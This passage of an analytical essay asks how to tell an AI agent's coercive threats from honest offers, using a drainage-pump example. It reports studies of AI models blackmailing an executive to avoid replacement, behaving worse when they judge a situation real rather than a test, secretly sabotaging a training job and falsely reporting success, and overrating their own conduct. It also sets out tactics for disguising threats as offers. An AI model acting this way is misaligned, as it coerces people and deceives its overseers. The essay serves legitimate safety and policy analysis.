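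The most important difference is that the vase doesn't anticipate what the agent will do, so a simulator can work out what would have happened to it if the agent had stood still. Ben pays because he predicts that A will stop the pump if he refuses, and A makes its demand because it predicts that Ben will pay. What A would have done otherwise is therefore part of the bargaining. An inaction baseline leaves this out by assuming that A does nothing. That makes the calculation easier, but the comparison no longer shows whether A is creating a danger or reporting one.

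### Choosing a default other than doing nothing

Work on the causal definition of harm has moved away from treating inaction as the only baseline. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) measures the harm an action does by comparing its outcome with what would have happened under a default action, which can be something other than doing nothing. A shop assistant who doesn't give a passer-by a set of golf clubs hasn't harmed him. But if he has already paid for them, the natural default is to hand them over, so keeping them harms him.

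Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of welfare instead of a default action. An event is harmful only if it causes an outcome below that level and some alternative would have led to a better one. They object that if harm is always relative to a default action, an agent that takes the default action can never do harm. A doctor who follows the guidelines and gives a patient a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction has surely harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues deal with a similar case by choosing "no treatment" as the default, which works, but the result then depends heavily on which default they choose. The objection is plainly right in the pump case, because if stopping the pump is A's default action, A can never harm Ben by stopping it.

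Neither definition gives a general way to choose the default. Beckers and colleagues think a diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, who almost always gets tips and depends on them for much of his income, but not a waiter in a European country where nobody would expect a tip. The default here seems to combine what usually happens with what the waiter may fairly count on, much like Nozick's "expected course of events". They regard this flexibility as an advantage because it shows exactly where people disagree. That helps in an argument between philosophers, but a rule for A has to settle the disagreement before A writes to Ben.

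A variant of an example from the harm literature exposes a gap in the predictive test. In the original, from Richens and colleagues, Alice steals one of Bob's two dollars just before Eve, a better thief, would have stolen both, and Eve then leaves him alone. Now suppose Alice instead demands one dollar and says she will take both if Bob refuses. If she had kept quiet, Eve would have taken both, so refusing leaves Bob no worse off than he would have been, and the test counts the demand as an offer. Two robbers could each use this reasoning to excuse a demand, since the other would have robbed the victim anyway.

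Richens and colleagues handle the theft by holding Eve's conduct fixed. Eve doesn't rob Bob in the actual case, so they compare Alice's theft with a world in which neither thief robs him. By the same method, Bob's baseline for Alice's demand would be two dollars, and the demand would be a threat. Beckers and colleagues object that this method lets the modeler choose which effects to leave out. A ban could limit that freedom with a fixed rule that an agent may not rely on harm another agent would have done. The drawback is that some deals with Alice would leave Bob better off than Eve would.

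The definition also treats chance differently from the predictive test. Richens and colleagues compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One cures 60 per cent and has no effect on the rest, while the other cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Under either, 80 per cent survive. They put the expected harm of the first treatment at zero and that of the second at 0.1, because half of the 20 per cent it kills would have recovered without treatment. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar comparison between two actions to show that an action can be better on average and still harm many people.

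Comparing averages makes more sense for threats. Suppose A would toss a coin to decide whether to pump this season, and would toss it again if Ben refused to pay. Ben has an even chance of drainage either way, so his shortfall is zero. But there is a one in four chance that the first toss would have kept the pump on and the second stops it, so the expected harm under the counterfactual definition is 15. That is above the margin of 10, although refusing doesn't worsen Ben's prospects. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, give another reason for using averages. They show that the counterfactual definition can rank three tuberculosis treatments in a circle, with B less harmful than A, C less harmful than B, and C more harmful than A. This can't happen when treatments are ranked by expected utility.

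*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) avoids choosing a baseline by checking what the agent had permission to do. It tests 11 language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and tickets, and looks for unauthorised side effects such as a message to the wrong person. It finds violations in 15.2 per cent of runs, and in 38.8 per cent of runs on ambiguous tasks. Checking permission is a practical way to catch careless agents, but it doesn't separate threats from offers, because A's principal has the right to stop the pump and may have authorised the letter to Ben.

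Alternatively, a contract could fix the default before the agent acts. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes insurance that charges an agent for each risky action by comparing it with a safe default. If the action is sending an email, the default is saving a draft. The operator can't choose the default after seeing the charge, because it would then pick whichever default made the charge lowest.

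Chen's scheme also suggests a way to stop A from splitting a large threat into small daily ones. Each charge is the increase in a function of total exposure, so the charges add up to the same amount however the agent divides its actions. If a rule applied this to Ben's total losses and charged A for everything above the margin of 10, A's total charge for a season's loss of 60 would be 50, whether it made one demand or a hundred. Chen warns that this works only within a fixed boundary, so a rule would also have to add in demands that A made through other companies or agents.

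A fixed default removes only part of the need for prediction. In Chen's scheme, the natural default is for A to leave its letter as a draft. But the comparison also needs a "continuation policy", which specifies what the agent does afterwards. After leaving the letter unsent, A might keep the pump running or switch it off. The contract could say that the pump keeps running, but that would give Ben a right to drainage that A's principal never granted him. If the contract doesn't specify what A does next, someone still has to predict it.

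## Who would compute the prediction, and how reliable would it be?

Suppose Ben receives A's demand for 30 and complains. Someone has to estimate p, the probability that A would have stopped the pump if it had been unable to make a threat. A could state p, or Ben's agent could estimate it. A neutral body could rerun a copy of A in the same situation with the demand removed. It could also rely on a policy that A's principal might have registered beforehand, such as stopping the pump whenever it costs more than 20 to run. Or it could look at what comparable agents have done in similar positions instead of examining A.

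| Source of the estimate | What it has to know | Who gains from its likely errors | What it exposes about A's principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's own statement | how A would have behaved, and why | A's principal | whatever A chooses to disclose |
| Ben's agent | A's costs and habits, seen from outside | Ben | little, unless it can inspect A's accounts |
| Neutral rerun | A's program, settings, instructions, memory and inputs | whoever can influence the reconstruction | almost everything A knew |
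| Registered policy | which circumstances will arise | A's principal, who wrote it | plans and break-even prices |
| Comparable agents | which agents and situations are comparable | principals more generous than average | nothing |

A could supply the prediction most easily, but it also has the most obvious motive to mislead, since its principal can collect 30 if A persuades people that p is above 5/6. Ben's agent serves Ben best by arguing that p is 0. It also lacks the facts, because it can look up the market price of electricity but not the price A's principal pays. A rule could let it inspect the principal's accounts, but it would then learn more than p. If running the pump costs 30, it would learn that a payment just over 10 would keep the pump on, so it would offer 11.

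To rerun A, a neutral body would need every input A had that day. If A also handles its principal's post, those inputs might include medical letters or divorce papers. The body could publish only its estimate, but the principal would still have to trust it with the inputs.

A registered policy avoids the need for a forecast after the dispute begins, provided that somebody foresaw the circumstances. A policy about running costs is no help if A would have stopped the pump because of a cracked bearing. (A principal could also write the policy with future demands in mind, which is a problem of manipulation.)

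Using the record of comparable agents protects the principal's privacy, but A may be unusual. If nine in ten comparable agents would stop a pump that loses 10 a season, the estimate of p is 0.9 and the ban permits the demand, even if A's principal is fond of Ben and would have kept the pump on without payment. Conversely, if a principal is unusually strict, his agent's honest warnings may count as threats.

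### A difference of one run in twenty

With a margin of 10, the cut-off for p is 5/6, or about 0.83. An estimate of 0.80 gives Ben a shortfall of 12, so the rule bans the demand. An estimate of 0.85 gives a shortfall of 9, so the rule permits it. A neutral body that reran A 20 times would get 0.80 if A stopped the pump in 16 runs and 0.85 if A stopped it in 17, so a single run could decide whether the demand is banned.

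With 20 reruns, chance alone would often produce the wrong answer. If p is really 0.80, the reruns would wrongly clear A about 41 per cent of the time, and if p is 0.85, they would wrongly condemn it about 35 per cent of the time. The body would need about 550 reruns to be 95 per cent confident that a p of 0.80 is below the cut-off, and about 1,800 to be as confident that a p of 0.85 is above it, because 0.85 is closer to the cut-off. Extra reruns would not help if the body had left out an email that A had read that morning.

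Higher stakes require more precision if the margin stays at 10. If Ben stood to lose 600 instead of 60, a p of 0.98 would give a shortfall of 12 and a p of 0.985 would give 9.

Many cases will not be this close. When the pump earns 20 and costs 5, p is probably near 0, and even a badly mistaken estimate of 0.5 gives a shortfall of 30, so the demand is still a threat. The test therefore doesn't need an excellent forecaster for every dispute, but it does need one for agents that were undecided or can make themselves look undecided.

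### Do language models know what they would do?

The nearest current equivalents of A run on large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. If a model had information about its own conduct that outsiders could not discover, asking it for the prediction might be worthwhile despite its bias.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well models from six companies predict their own behavior. They ran some models both with and without a reasoning mode and counted each version separately. Their nine sets of tests covered such things as whether a model gives up a correct answer when a user objects. They measured how often each model misbehaved or succeeded under various conditions, asked it to predict those rates, and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions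 rose and fell exactly in line with the measured rates, and 0 would mean that they did not track them at all.

Models that saw only a description of the situation scored 0.04. Those that saw the exact test questions scored 0.24, but they scored no lower (0.28) when asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves. Other models' predictions about themselves matched a model's conduct better (0.35) than its own predictions did. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model describing itself is mostly describing AI assistants in general. If so, A's statement about the pump would be little more reliable than the opinion of an unrelated agent that had seen the same facts.

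The models also predicted their own conduct too favorably. On tests where a high rate was harmful, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. Even when shown a full blackmail scenario, they nearly always predicted that they would never misbehave, although several did.

In the pump case, this kind of flattery could count against A. If A plays down the harm it would do, it will claim that it would have kept the pump running, and its demand will then count as a threat. But A stands to gain 30 by claiming the opposite, so it is hard to guess which way its statement would err.

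Other studies find that models describe themselves badly. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote a questionnaire about habits specific to language models, such as refusing too often. The answers barely matched human ratings of the models' behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.09, though models were better at judging how wordy they were. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models how they deal with their own mistakes. The models said they would openly admit them in 96.4 per cent of answers, but did so in only 22.9 per cent of observed cases. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that the personality traits models claim rarely carry over into their behaviour.

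*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) offers some contrary evidence. It reports that a model's answers to detailed questions predict its behaviour in the same session about as well as people's stated intentions predict theirs. When the questions came in a separate session, the answers no longer predicted sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but they predicted how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy almost as well as before. A rule could therefore require A to record its estimate of p in the session in which it writes to Ben, rather than months later, though A would still have a motive to exaggerate.

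Training models to predict their own behavior may also help. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which models trained this way did better than other models trained to predict the same behavior, and infers that each model has privileged access to what it has learned. But *Looking Inward* (2024), which reports such experiments, found that models without this training mostly did worse than they would have by always guessing the most common answer.

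### Would records or reruns do better?

The best predictor that Blandfort and Pawar tried was the average measured behaviour of other models, which can be calculated without consulting the model itself. Its correlation of 0.53 is encouraging for judging A by comparable agents, but the correlation varied widely between tests. It was 0.83 for how well models answered factual questions on different subjects. In a simulated airline, where customers kept pressing an agent to break company policy, it was −0.09, because the models differed much more in which requests they gave in to. Deciding whether to stop a pump seems more like the airline job than like answering factual questions.

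Reruns have a different weakness, which is that changes to the situation or the model can change what A does. Blandfort and Pawar also had a program write new scenarios resembling the original tests. Models' behaviour in these scenarios had a correlation of only 0.14 with their behaviour in the original tests, although it reached 0.56 for scenarios involving blackmail and similar misconduct. An imitation of A's situation may therefore be a poor substitute for the real files, but using the real files would reduce the principal's privacy. The body would also need the same version of A with the same settings, because turning on a model's reasoning mode sometimes changed what it did. Companies alter the models they offer, so the right version may not exist by the time Ben complains.

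Ben's agent may be able to predict A's conduct better than its position suggests. When a separate model saw the tested model's past results, it predicted the remaining results better than the tested model did with the same record (0.28 to 0.19). A record of A's past conduct would therefore help Ben's agent make the prediction, if A's principal had to disclose it.

### Anthropic's blackmail experiments

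The best-known experiments on threats by AI agents show how much a prediction can depend on details. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* describes 2025 tests in which 16 models played Alex, an agent that read and sent email for a fictional company. Alex learned from the emails that an executive, Kyle, was having an affair and planned to replace Alex that afternoon. In the main version, Alex also had instructions to serve American interests, a goal the company was abandoning. Nobody told Alex to threaten Kyle, but the designers closed off other options, for example by making the rest of the board unreachable.

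Anthropic ran each model 100 times in each version. The second column below is for a version in which Alex had no assigned goal and still faced replacement, but by a system with the same priorities.

| Model | Blackmail, goal conflict and replacement | Blackmail, replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% |
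| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4.1's rate fell from 80 per cent to zero when the goal conflict was removed, while Claude Opus 4's fell only from 96 to 86. Using a model's rate in one version to predict its rate in the other would have been roughly right for Opus but badly wrong for GPT-4.1.

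These rates measure how often a model made a demand, which is neither p nor q. Anthropic also ran a control in which Alex faced neither replacement nor a conflict of goals, and none of the models blackmailed Kyle. The control shows that the blackmail needed a motive, but not what Alex would have done with the same motive and no way to threaten anyone.

The predictive test needs runs that keep the affair, the replacement and the goal but give Alex no way to send Kyle a demand. The estimate of p is the share of these runs in which Alex exposes the affair. Alex would still need some way to expose it, because otherwise the estimate would be zero whatever its intentions. Two of Anthropic's runs suggest that p might be above zero. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.6 made no demand but told Kyle's wife about the affair in an email disguised as an automatic alert. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash told the whole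 company.

To estimate q, researchers would need a further run in which Kyle receives the demand and refuses. Anthropic's post reports neither run, but the company has published its code, so other researchers could add both with little effort.

Later models behave very differently in these scenarios. Blandfort and Pawar ran 24 versions of Anthropic's tests 20 times each, covering blackmail, leaking secrets and letting an executive die. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never took the harmful action. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated a blackmail and an espionage scenario and got mostly refusals or unfinished answers that were heading towards refusal. It warns that a real test will need harder and less public scenarios.

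*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports other failures. In a fictional AI laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment and interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. In one run, it replaced the data for a training job with zeros and reported that the job had succeeded. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered secretly, although many interfered openly. Lynch and colleagues warn that they searched for interesting failures and that 20 runs per model are too few to rank the models.

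A record based on the 2025 blackmail rates would be badly out of date for the newest models, and a clean record on blackmail would not show how they behave in other situations.

### Do tests show what agents do in use?

An agent may behave differently in a neutral rerun if it recognises that the rerun is a test. Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to decide before acting whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. Over 500 runs, it blackmailed Kyle in 55.1 per cent of the cases where it said the situation was real and in 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was in an evaluation. Anthropic cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reveal what it believes.

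Models sometimes suspect that they are being tested, and nobody can correct for this by multiplying test results by a fixed factor. Lynch and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12, compared with 4 of the other 8. These numbers are too small to show whether sabotage is more or less common when the model suspects a test. Blandfort and Pawar can't rule out that the newest models scored zero on blackmail because they recognised the tests.

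If A behaves better when it suspects it is in a rerun, it will keep the pump on more often there than it would have in the real case. The body's estimate of p will then be too low, and an honest warning will look like a threat. If A also works out what the rerun is for, it has a reason to stop the pump every time, which would make a real threat look like a warning.

Agents' behavior in real use is also evidence. Lynch and colleagues mention an incident in which a volunteer software maintainer rejected an autonomous agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Such incidents show what agents can do outside a simulation, but not how often they do it, because nobody knows how many agents accepted a similar refusal.

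Telling a model that it may be audited can also change its conduct. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, a study for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, repeated the blackmail scenario with three models, giving them stated audit probabilities from 0 to 95 per cent. Harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points as the stated probability rose. Warnings that engineers would lose their jobs, or that other copies of the agent would be shut down, had no consistent effect. When the instructions openly called the scenario an evaluation, Claude Opus 4's behaviour hardly changed, DeepSeek-R1's improved somewhat, and Claude Sonnet 4 behaved about as well as when told an audit was very likely.

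Regular audits might prevent many threats, which would mostly help a ban on coercion. But if comparable agents worked without audits and A expects one, their record may be a poor guide to A's conduct.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A published prediction can have a similar effect. Suppose A's cheap electricity contract is about to end, and running the pump earns 20 without any payment from Ben. If the principal renews the contract, the pump will cost 5 to run, leaving a profit of 15. If he lets it lapse, the pump will cost 25 to run, for a loss of 5.

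If the body predicts that he will let the contract lapse, it will permit A to demand 30 once it lapses. With Ben's money, the pump then makes 25, which is more than 15, so he has a reason to let it lapse. If the body predicts that he will renew, it will forbid the demand, and he will renew because 15 is better than nothing. Whichever prediction the body makes comes true, so the outcome could not prove it wrong.

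Elhauge's baseline avoids this circularity because the body has to predict only what the principal would do with no prospect of payment. He would renew, so the body should forbid the demand even if he actually lets the contract lapse.

Even with that baseline, publishing a prediction can change what people do. If Ben reads that A will very probably stop the pump, he may dig his own drain, and he then has less to lose. The same prediction might embarrass the principal into keeping the pump on. Sealing the prediction would avoid both reactions, but A needs to know whether it may write to Ben before it does so, and a capable agent could probably guess the prediction anyway.

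Training an agent to predict its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the kind of behaviour in the records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their answers partly described their behaviour before the training. Certifying A's predictions about itself would therefore require measuring its behaviour again after the training.

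### Judging an agent that is cleverer than the judge

The neutral body may also be less capable than A. It can copy A and run the copy many times, which gives it some advantages over a human court. But the body can't work out how A chose its words, and A may be able to predict how the body will reconstruct the case.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* considers how the ability to predict the other side affects threats. Even if two agents can read each other's source code, it isn't obvious which one would win. The proposer might see that the recipient will never pay and give up, or the recipient might see that the proposer has committed itself and pay. Where only one side can predict the other, some people argue that the worse predictor gains, because the better predictor can verify the worse one's commitments. For example, if the recipient has firmly decided never to pay and the proposer can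 see this, the proposer gains nothing by making a demand.

The argument helps a stubborn Ben more than it helps a judge, who has to find out what A would have done. But a judge can also commit publicly to treating every demand as a threat unless A has documents showing a reason to stop the pump. A could predict this rule perfectly, but being cleverer than the judge wouldn't help A, except perhaps in producing documents.

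The same essay suggests defining the default as what an agent would have done if it had only been maximising its own utility, though it describes this notion as vague. For the pump, the judge would need to do little more than compare what it earns with what it costs to run. The prediction would be wrong if the principal was fond of Ben or hated him, but the judge wouldn't have to work out anyone's motives.

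### How contract law deals with uncertain predictions

Courts have always had to decide what people would have done without being able to rerun them. American contract law generally treats a threat as improper unless the threatened act has an objective reason or would bring the proposer a significant benefit. A market change that makes a contract unprofitable can be such a reason. If A paid 25 for electricity to run a pump that earned 20, A would have an objective reason to stop.

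Elhauge argues that anger and spite shouldn't count, even though an angry person may really carry out an act that costs them money. Anger is easy to fake, and a court would have to measure it to know whether it outweighed the cost. People may also work themselves into a rage, or build a reputation for it, to make their threats more effective. Even if an AI agent has no temper, its developers could give it preferences that serve the same purpose.

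This rule wrongly burdens proposers who have real reasons but can't prove them. Suppose A's principal hates the noise of the pump and has privately decided to switch it off, although it makes a profit. The rule forbids A to ask Ben for 30 to keep it running, because there is no objective reason to stop. The principal then switches the pump off, so the rule harms Ben as well.

The terms of a demand can also show whether the stated reason is genuine. In a 1971 New York case, Austin supplied Loral with gear parts for navy radar sets. Austin threatened to stop deliveries unless Loral ordered all the gear parts for a second contract from it and paid more under the first, even for parts Loral had already received. Austin claimed its costs had risen. Elhauge points out that a supplier losing money on gear parts would be unlikely to insist on making more of them, and that rising costs can't explain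 a higher price for parts already delivered. By the same reasoning, a judge should be suspicious if A blamed the price of electricity but also demanded payment for last season's drainage.

An earlier agreement can also be evidence. In another of Elhauge's examples, a contract provides for a higher price if costs rise by more than 10 per cent. Costs rise by 17 per cent, and the supplier threatens to stop work unless it gets more than that price. The threat is probably contrived, because the supplier had already agreed what would be enough to keep it working. A registered policy could provide the same kind of evidence about A.

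None of this guarantees that the facts found are correct. Elhauge notes that some scholars, including Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, dispute what the courts found about the Alaskan fishermen. If the nets really were defective, the fishermen may have been giving an honest warning.

The other rule of proof is the threshold of significant harm, which the margin m is modelled on. It wrongly burdens people who receive small contrived threats. If stopping the pump for a fortnight would cost Ben 9, A is allowed to threaten to stop it and charge him 8 to leave it on, even if A would never otherwise have stopped it.

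Courts don't apply this threshold when a party has to give up more under an existing contract and gets nothing new in return. Elhauge explains that nobody would accept such a change unless refusing would be worse, so the change is itself evidence of harm. That exception would help Ben with small threats if he had a contract for drainage. Without one, it is unclear whether another season of pumping would count as something new.

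The remaining question is who has to prove p, and how convincingly. Suppose the neutral body reruns A 20 times, and a party proves its case only if, with p exactly at the cut-off, a result at least as favourable to that party would occur less than 5% of the time. If A has to prove that its message was a warning, it succeeds only if it stops the pump in all 20 runs. If Ben has to prove that the message was a threat, he succeeds only if A stops the pump in 13 runs or fewer. If A stops it in 14 to 19 runs, whoever has the burden of proof loses.

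There is a good case for putting the burden of proof on A, because it has the accounts and can easily keep records, while Ben doesn't have its files or a copy of its program. This hurts principals whose agents would very probably have stopped the pump but can't prove it to this standard, and neighbours who would have paid them to keep it running.

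## How could an agent change its predictable conduct in advance?

Putting the burden of proof on A protects Ben only if A has no good reason to stop the pump, and A can create one. If A arranges matters so that pumping for free really would lose money, it can open its accounts to anyone and still ask Ben for 30. In baseline manipulation like this, an agent adopts conduct that will harm the recipient by default, whoever makes the prediction records that conduct as the baseline, and the agent then sells relief from it as an offer. For example, A decided to give up cheap electricity before writing to its four neighbours.

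### Buying a reason to stop

Suppose the pump earns its 20 because A's principal uses the water in his greenhouses. A buys a season's water from a supplier for 12. The greenhouses no longer need the pump, so running it would cost 5 and earn nothing, and anyone predicting A's conduct will expect A to turn it off. A offers to keep the pump running if Ben pays 30, and Ben pays.

| | A's principal | Ben | Total |
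|---|---|---|---|
| A pumps for free | 15 | 100 | 115 |
| A buys water and Ben pays 30 | 33 | 70 | 103 |
| A buys water and Ben refuses | 8 | 40 | 48 |

If Ben pays, the principal gains 18 and Ben loses 30. The other 12 went on water that nobody needed.

If A had written to Ben before buying the water, p would have been 0, Ben's shortfall would have been 60, and the demand would have been a threat. After the purchase, p is 1, the shortfall is 0, and the demand is an offer. Yet A's message could be the same in both cases, and in both Ben would be left with 40 if he refused.

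On Elhauge's baseline, the demand is still a threat. A would not have bought the water without the prospect of payment, because the purchase alone leaves its principal with 8 instead of 15. But someone has to establish why A bought the water, which gets harder as the price falls. At a price of 6, the purchase alone would leave the principal with 14, only 1 less than before, and A could easily explain the difference by saying that mains water is more reliable than an old pump. At a price of 4, A would have had an ordinary reason to buy the water.

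The purchase is worthwhile even if Ben will probably refuse. Let s be the probability that he pays. After the purchase, the principal can expect 8 + 25s, which is more than 15 if s is above 0.28. If A threatened Ben without buying water, and stopped the pump when he refused, the principal could expect 45s, which is more than 15 only if s is above a third. The water costs 12, but it leaves the principal with 8 instead of nothing if Ben refuses. When s is below 0.4, A does better by buying the water than by making a bare threat, even if no rule forbids threats.

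If most recipients pay, A seldom has to carry out the harmful default, so the tactic costs A little and is hard to notice. If nine in ten neighbours pay, for example, an inspector would find nine dry fields, nine voluntary contracts and only one flooded field. The tactic can still be very wasteful, because A would spend up to 30 on water to collect 30 from Ben, or up to 59 if it could charge him 59.

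### Changing the agent itself

A doesn't need to buy anything if somebody can change what it wants. Suppose its principal has A modified so that it counts a dry field next door as a loss of 20. Pumping for free is now worth 15 − 20 = −5 to A, so it will stop. Pumping for 30 is worth 45 − 20 = 25, so it will accept Ben's money. The principal doesn't share A's new dislike and collects 45, which is 12 more than he would get by buying water. Any dislike between 15 and 45 would work, but one above 45 would make A turn down the payment.

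The discussions of blackmail that suggested imagining an unresponsive recipient also noted that if people accept offers and reject threats, an agent can gain by making itself slightly sadistic and changing nothing else, because its threats will then look like offers. A predictive test would therefore give the owners of AI agents a reason to make those agents spiteful.

One answer is that a recipient can still treat the resulting proposal as a threat, because the agent changed itself only because it expected people to respond to incentives. That is right about A, but it doesn't tell Ben how to distinguish a dislike that somebody added for profit from one that A always had. A neutral rerun wouldn't help him, because a copy of A has the same dislike and stops the pump every time.

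People can do something similar with their tempers. Elhauge worries that anger may be contrived, and his example of a loan shark shows that contrived anger can also be real. The loan shark makes himself into someone who punishes people who don't pay, because this makes his threats believable. Once he has that character, he may kill a debtor even in secret, when the killing can't improve his reputation. Someone who investigated only the killing would find real anger and no hope of profit, even though he became that kind of person for profit.

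A binding commitment can have the same effect without changing anyone's character. A's principal could sign a contract that obliges him to pay a third party 20 if the pump ever runs for a neighbour who hasn't paid. Pumping for free would then leave him 5 worse off. The contract costs him nothing as long as A never pumps for free, and A can show it to Ben as proof of the commitment.

Debt can also work as a commitment. Elhauge points out that a company may be keeping a contract only because it would have to pay damages for breaking it. If the company borrows heavily, the other party can expect to recover less, and breaking the contract may become profitable. He adds that a party can raise its own costs by failing to avoid an increase. For example, it could let a cheap electricity contract expire. This is harder to detect because the accounts will show no unusual purchase.

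The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between powerful AI systems, also counts changes to an agent's values as commitments. That makes sense here because a penalty of 20 and a dislike worth 20 have the same effect on what A will do about the pump.

### Handing over the pump

The Center on Long-Term Risk also mentions that an AI could commit itself by deploying subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. Suppose A gives control of the pump to a small program that runs it only for neighbours who have paid. A can then truthfully tell Ben that it no longer decides whether the pump runs. Whether the test is applied to A or to the program, p is 1. Without a proposal, A would have done nothing, since it can no longer operate the pump, and the program would have stopped the pump anyway.

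Companies already do this with people. A customer who wants a refund may reach an employee whose job is to turn him away and who has no authority to agree to anything. Arguing with the employee is pointless, even though someone higher up chose to impose that limit. Letting others audit the program's instructions would help two agents that wanted to trust each other, but it would also convince Ben that he can't get his drainage without paying.

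### Building a record

In the cases so far, A changes what it would really do, so it benefits from an accurate prediction. A can also keep its real intentions and mislead the predictor.

Suppose the neutral body estimates p from A's conduct over the last 20 days on which nobody paid it. Each day of pumping in a 100-day season earns A's principal a profit of 0.15 and is worth 0.6 to Ben. A switches the pump off on 17 of the first 20 days, which costs its principal 2.55 and Ben 10.2, so the body puts p at 0.85. The remaining 80 days are worth 48 to Ben, so his estimated shortfall is 15 per cent of 48, or 7.2. This is below the margin of 10, so A may ask for 30. But A would have gone back to pumping every day, so the true value of p is 0 and the demand is a threat.

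The false record could last a long time. Once Ben starts paying, the pump runs every day, so the 17 idle days remain the most recent evidence of what A does without payment. A rerun that included A's real plans would expose this trick. Even a perfectly accurate rerun would not expose the purchase of water, because A really would stop the pump after buying it.

### Training every agent at once

A developer could change the default for all its customers. If it trains its agents never to let outsiders benefit for free, every copy of A will stop the pump unless the neighbour pays. A didn't choose this policy, and its principal may not know about it. A would not look unusual when compared with similar agents from the same developer. The developer profits because customers will pay more for an agent that collects 30 from each neighbour, and it can give respectable reasons for the policy, such as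 the legal risks of providing free services to strangers.

Ordinary businesses do something like this when they deliberately make the cheap version of a product worse. In the nineteenth century, railway companies put uncomfortable benches in third-class carriages so that more passengers would pay for second class. Software companies sell programs with restrictions that they lift for customers who buy the professional edition. Many people dislike these practices, but few would say that the railways were threatening their third-class passengers. A developer could defend its agent's training as the same kind of pricing. The comparison is weaker in Ben's case, because he was not A's customer and his field would have stayed dry if A had ignored him.

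### Racing to commit first

Ben can also make commitments. If A knows that Ben will never pay for drainage, buying water would only reduce its principal's profit from 15 to 8. The table lists the result for A's principal first and Ben's second.

| | Ben is free to pay | Ben has committed never to pay |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves things as they are | 15, 100 | 15, 100 |
| A buys water and demands 30 | 33, 70 | 8, 40 |

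If A buys the water first, Ben does better by paying, because he gets 70 instead of 40. If Ben commits himself first, A does better by leaving things alone. So each wants to act first. If both act before learning what the other has done, they end up with 8 and 40, the worst total in the table.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a similar race between two AIs, each of which can lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. Each AI needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before discovering that the demands are incompatible. Ben could be caught between such demands even if he commits to nothing himself. Suppose he needs both A's pump and a road controlled by another agent to earn the extra 60. If each agent locks in a demand for 36, which is 60 per cent of that sum, he would have to pay 72 to earn 60, so he would pay neither and all three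 would lose.

Each AI could instead demand 60 per cent unless it finds that the other has already made an incompatible commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that this would always solve the problem. An AI may fear that if its commitment gives way to high demands, the other AI will exploit this by making a high demand, so it may prefer a commitment that never gives way. Ben faces the same choice. If his refusal to pay lapses whenever A has already bought its water, A has a strong reason to buy the water quickly.

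Greater intelligence might not prevent such races, because each side has the same reason to adopt a policy that ignores what the other does. Other factors may favour one side, such as an agreement among all of A's neighbours not to pay, but the proposers might also cooperate.

A predictive test based only on A's situation when it writes to Ben makes this race worse. Completing a commitment beforehand would make A's demand more believable even without the test, but under the test it also turns the demand into an offer.

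### Manipulation by recipients

Ben can also manipulate the test by exaggerating how much he values drainage. Suppose A has a real reason to stop the pump and p is 0.9. Ben's true shortfall is 6, so A may offer to keep the pump on for 30. If Ben claims that drainage is worth 120 to him instead of 60, the calculated shortfall becomes 12 and the rule forbids A's demand for 30.

This lie often harms the liar, because A will then probably stop the pump. But exaggerating could benefit him if the rule entitles him to compensation, or if A's principal would rather run the pump at a loss than face an investigation.

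Ben could also raise his losses without lying. He might plant a crop that one flood would ruin, or fill in an old ditch he had kept as a precaution. He would then really stand to lose 120 if the pump stopped, and a demand that used to be an offer would become a threat. A rule that protects people from threats may encourage them to take such risks, much as insurance can make people careless. This may also hurt Ben, because the rule would forbid the warning that might have let him save his crop.

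Expectations are easier to manipulate than predictable conduct. If the baseline were what Ben expected before hearing from A, he could create a claim to free drainage by telling everyone that he was counting on it. He would also have a reason to avoid bad news, for example by leaving A's letters about electricity prices unopened. A predictive baseline prevents this because it doesn't depend on Ben's expectations.

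Finally, Ben could use the rule against A by telling it that he will accuse it of coercion unless it drains his field for free. If he would not otherwise have complained, this is itself a contrived threat, and his agent would break the ban by sending it.

### Evidence from electricity markets

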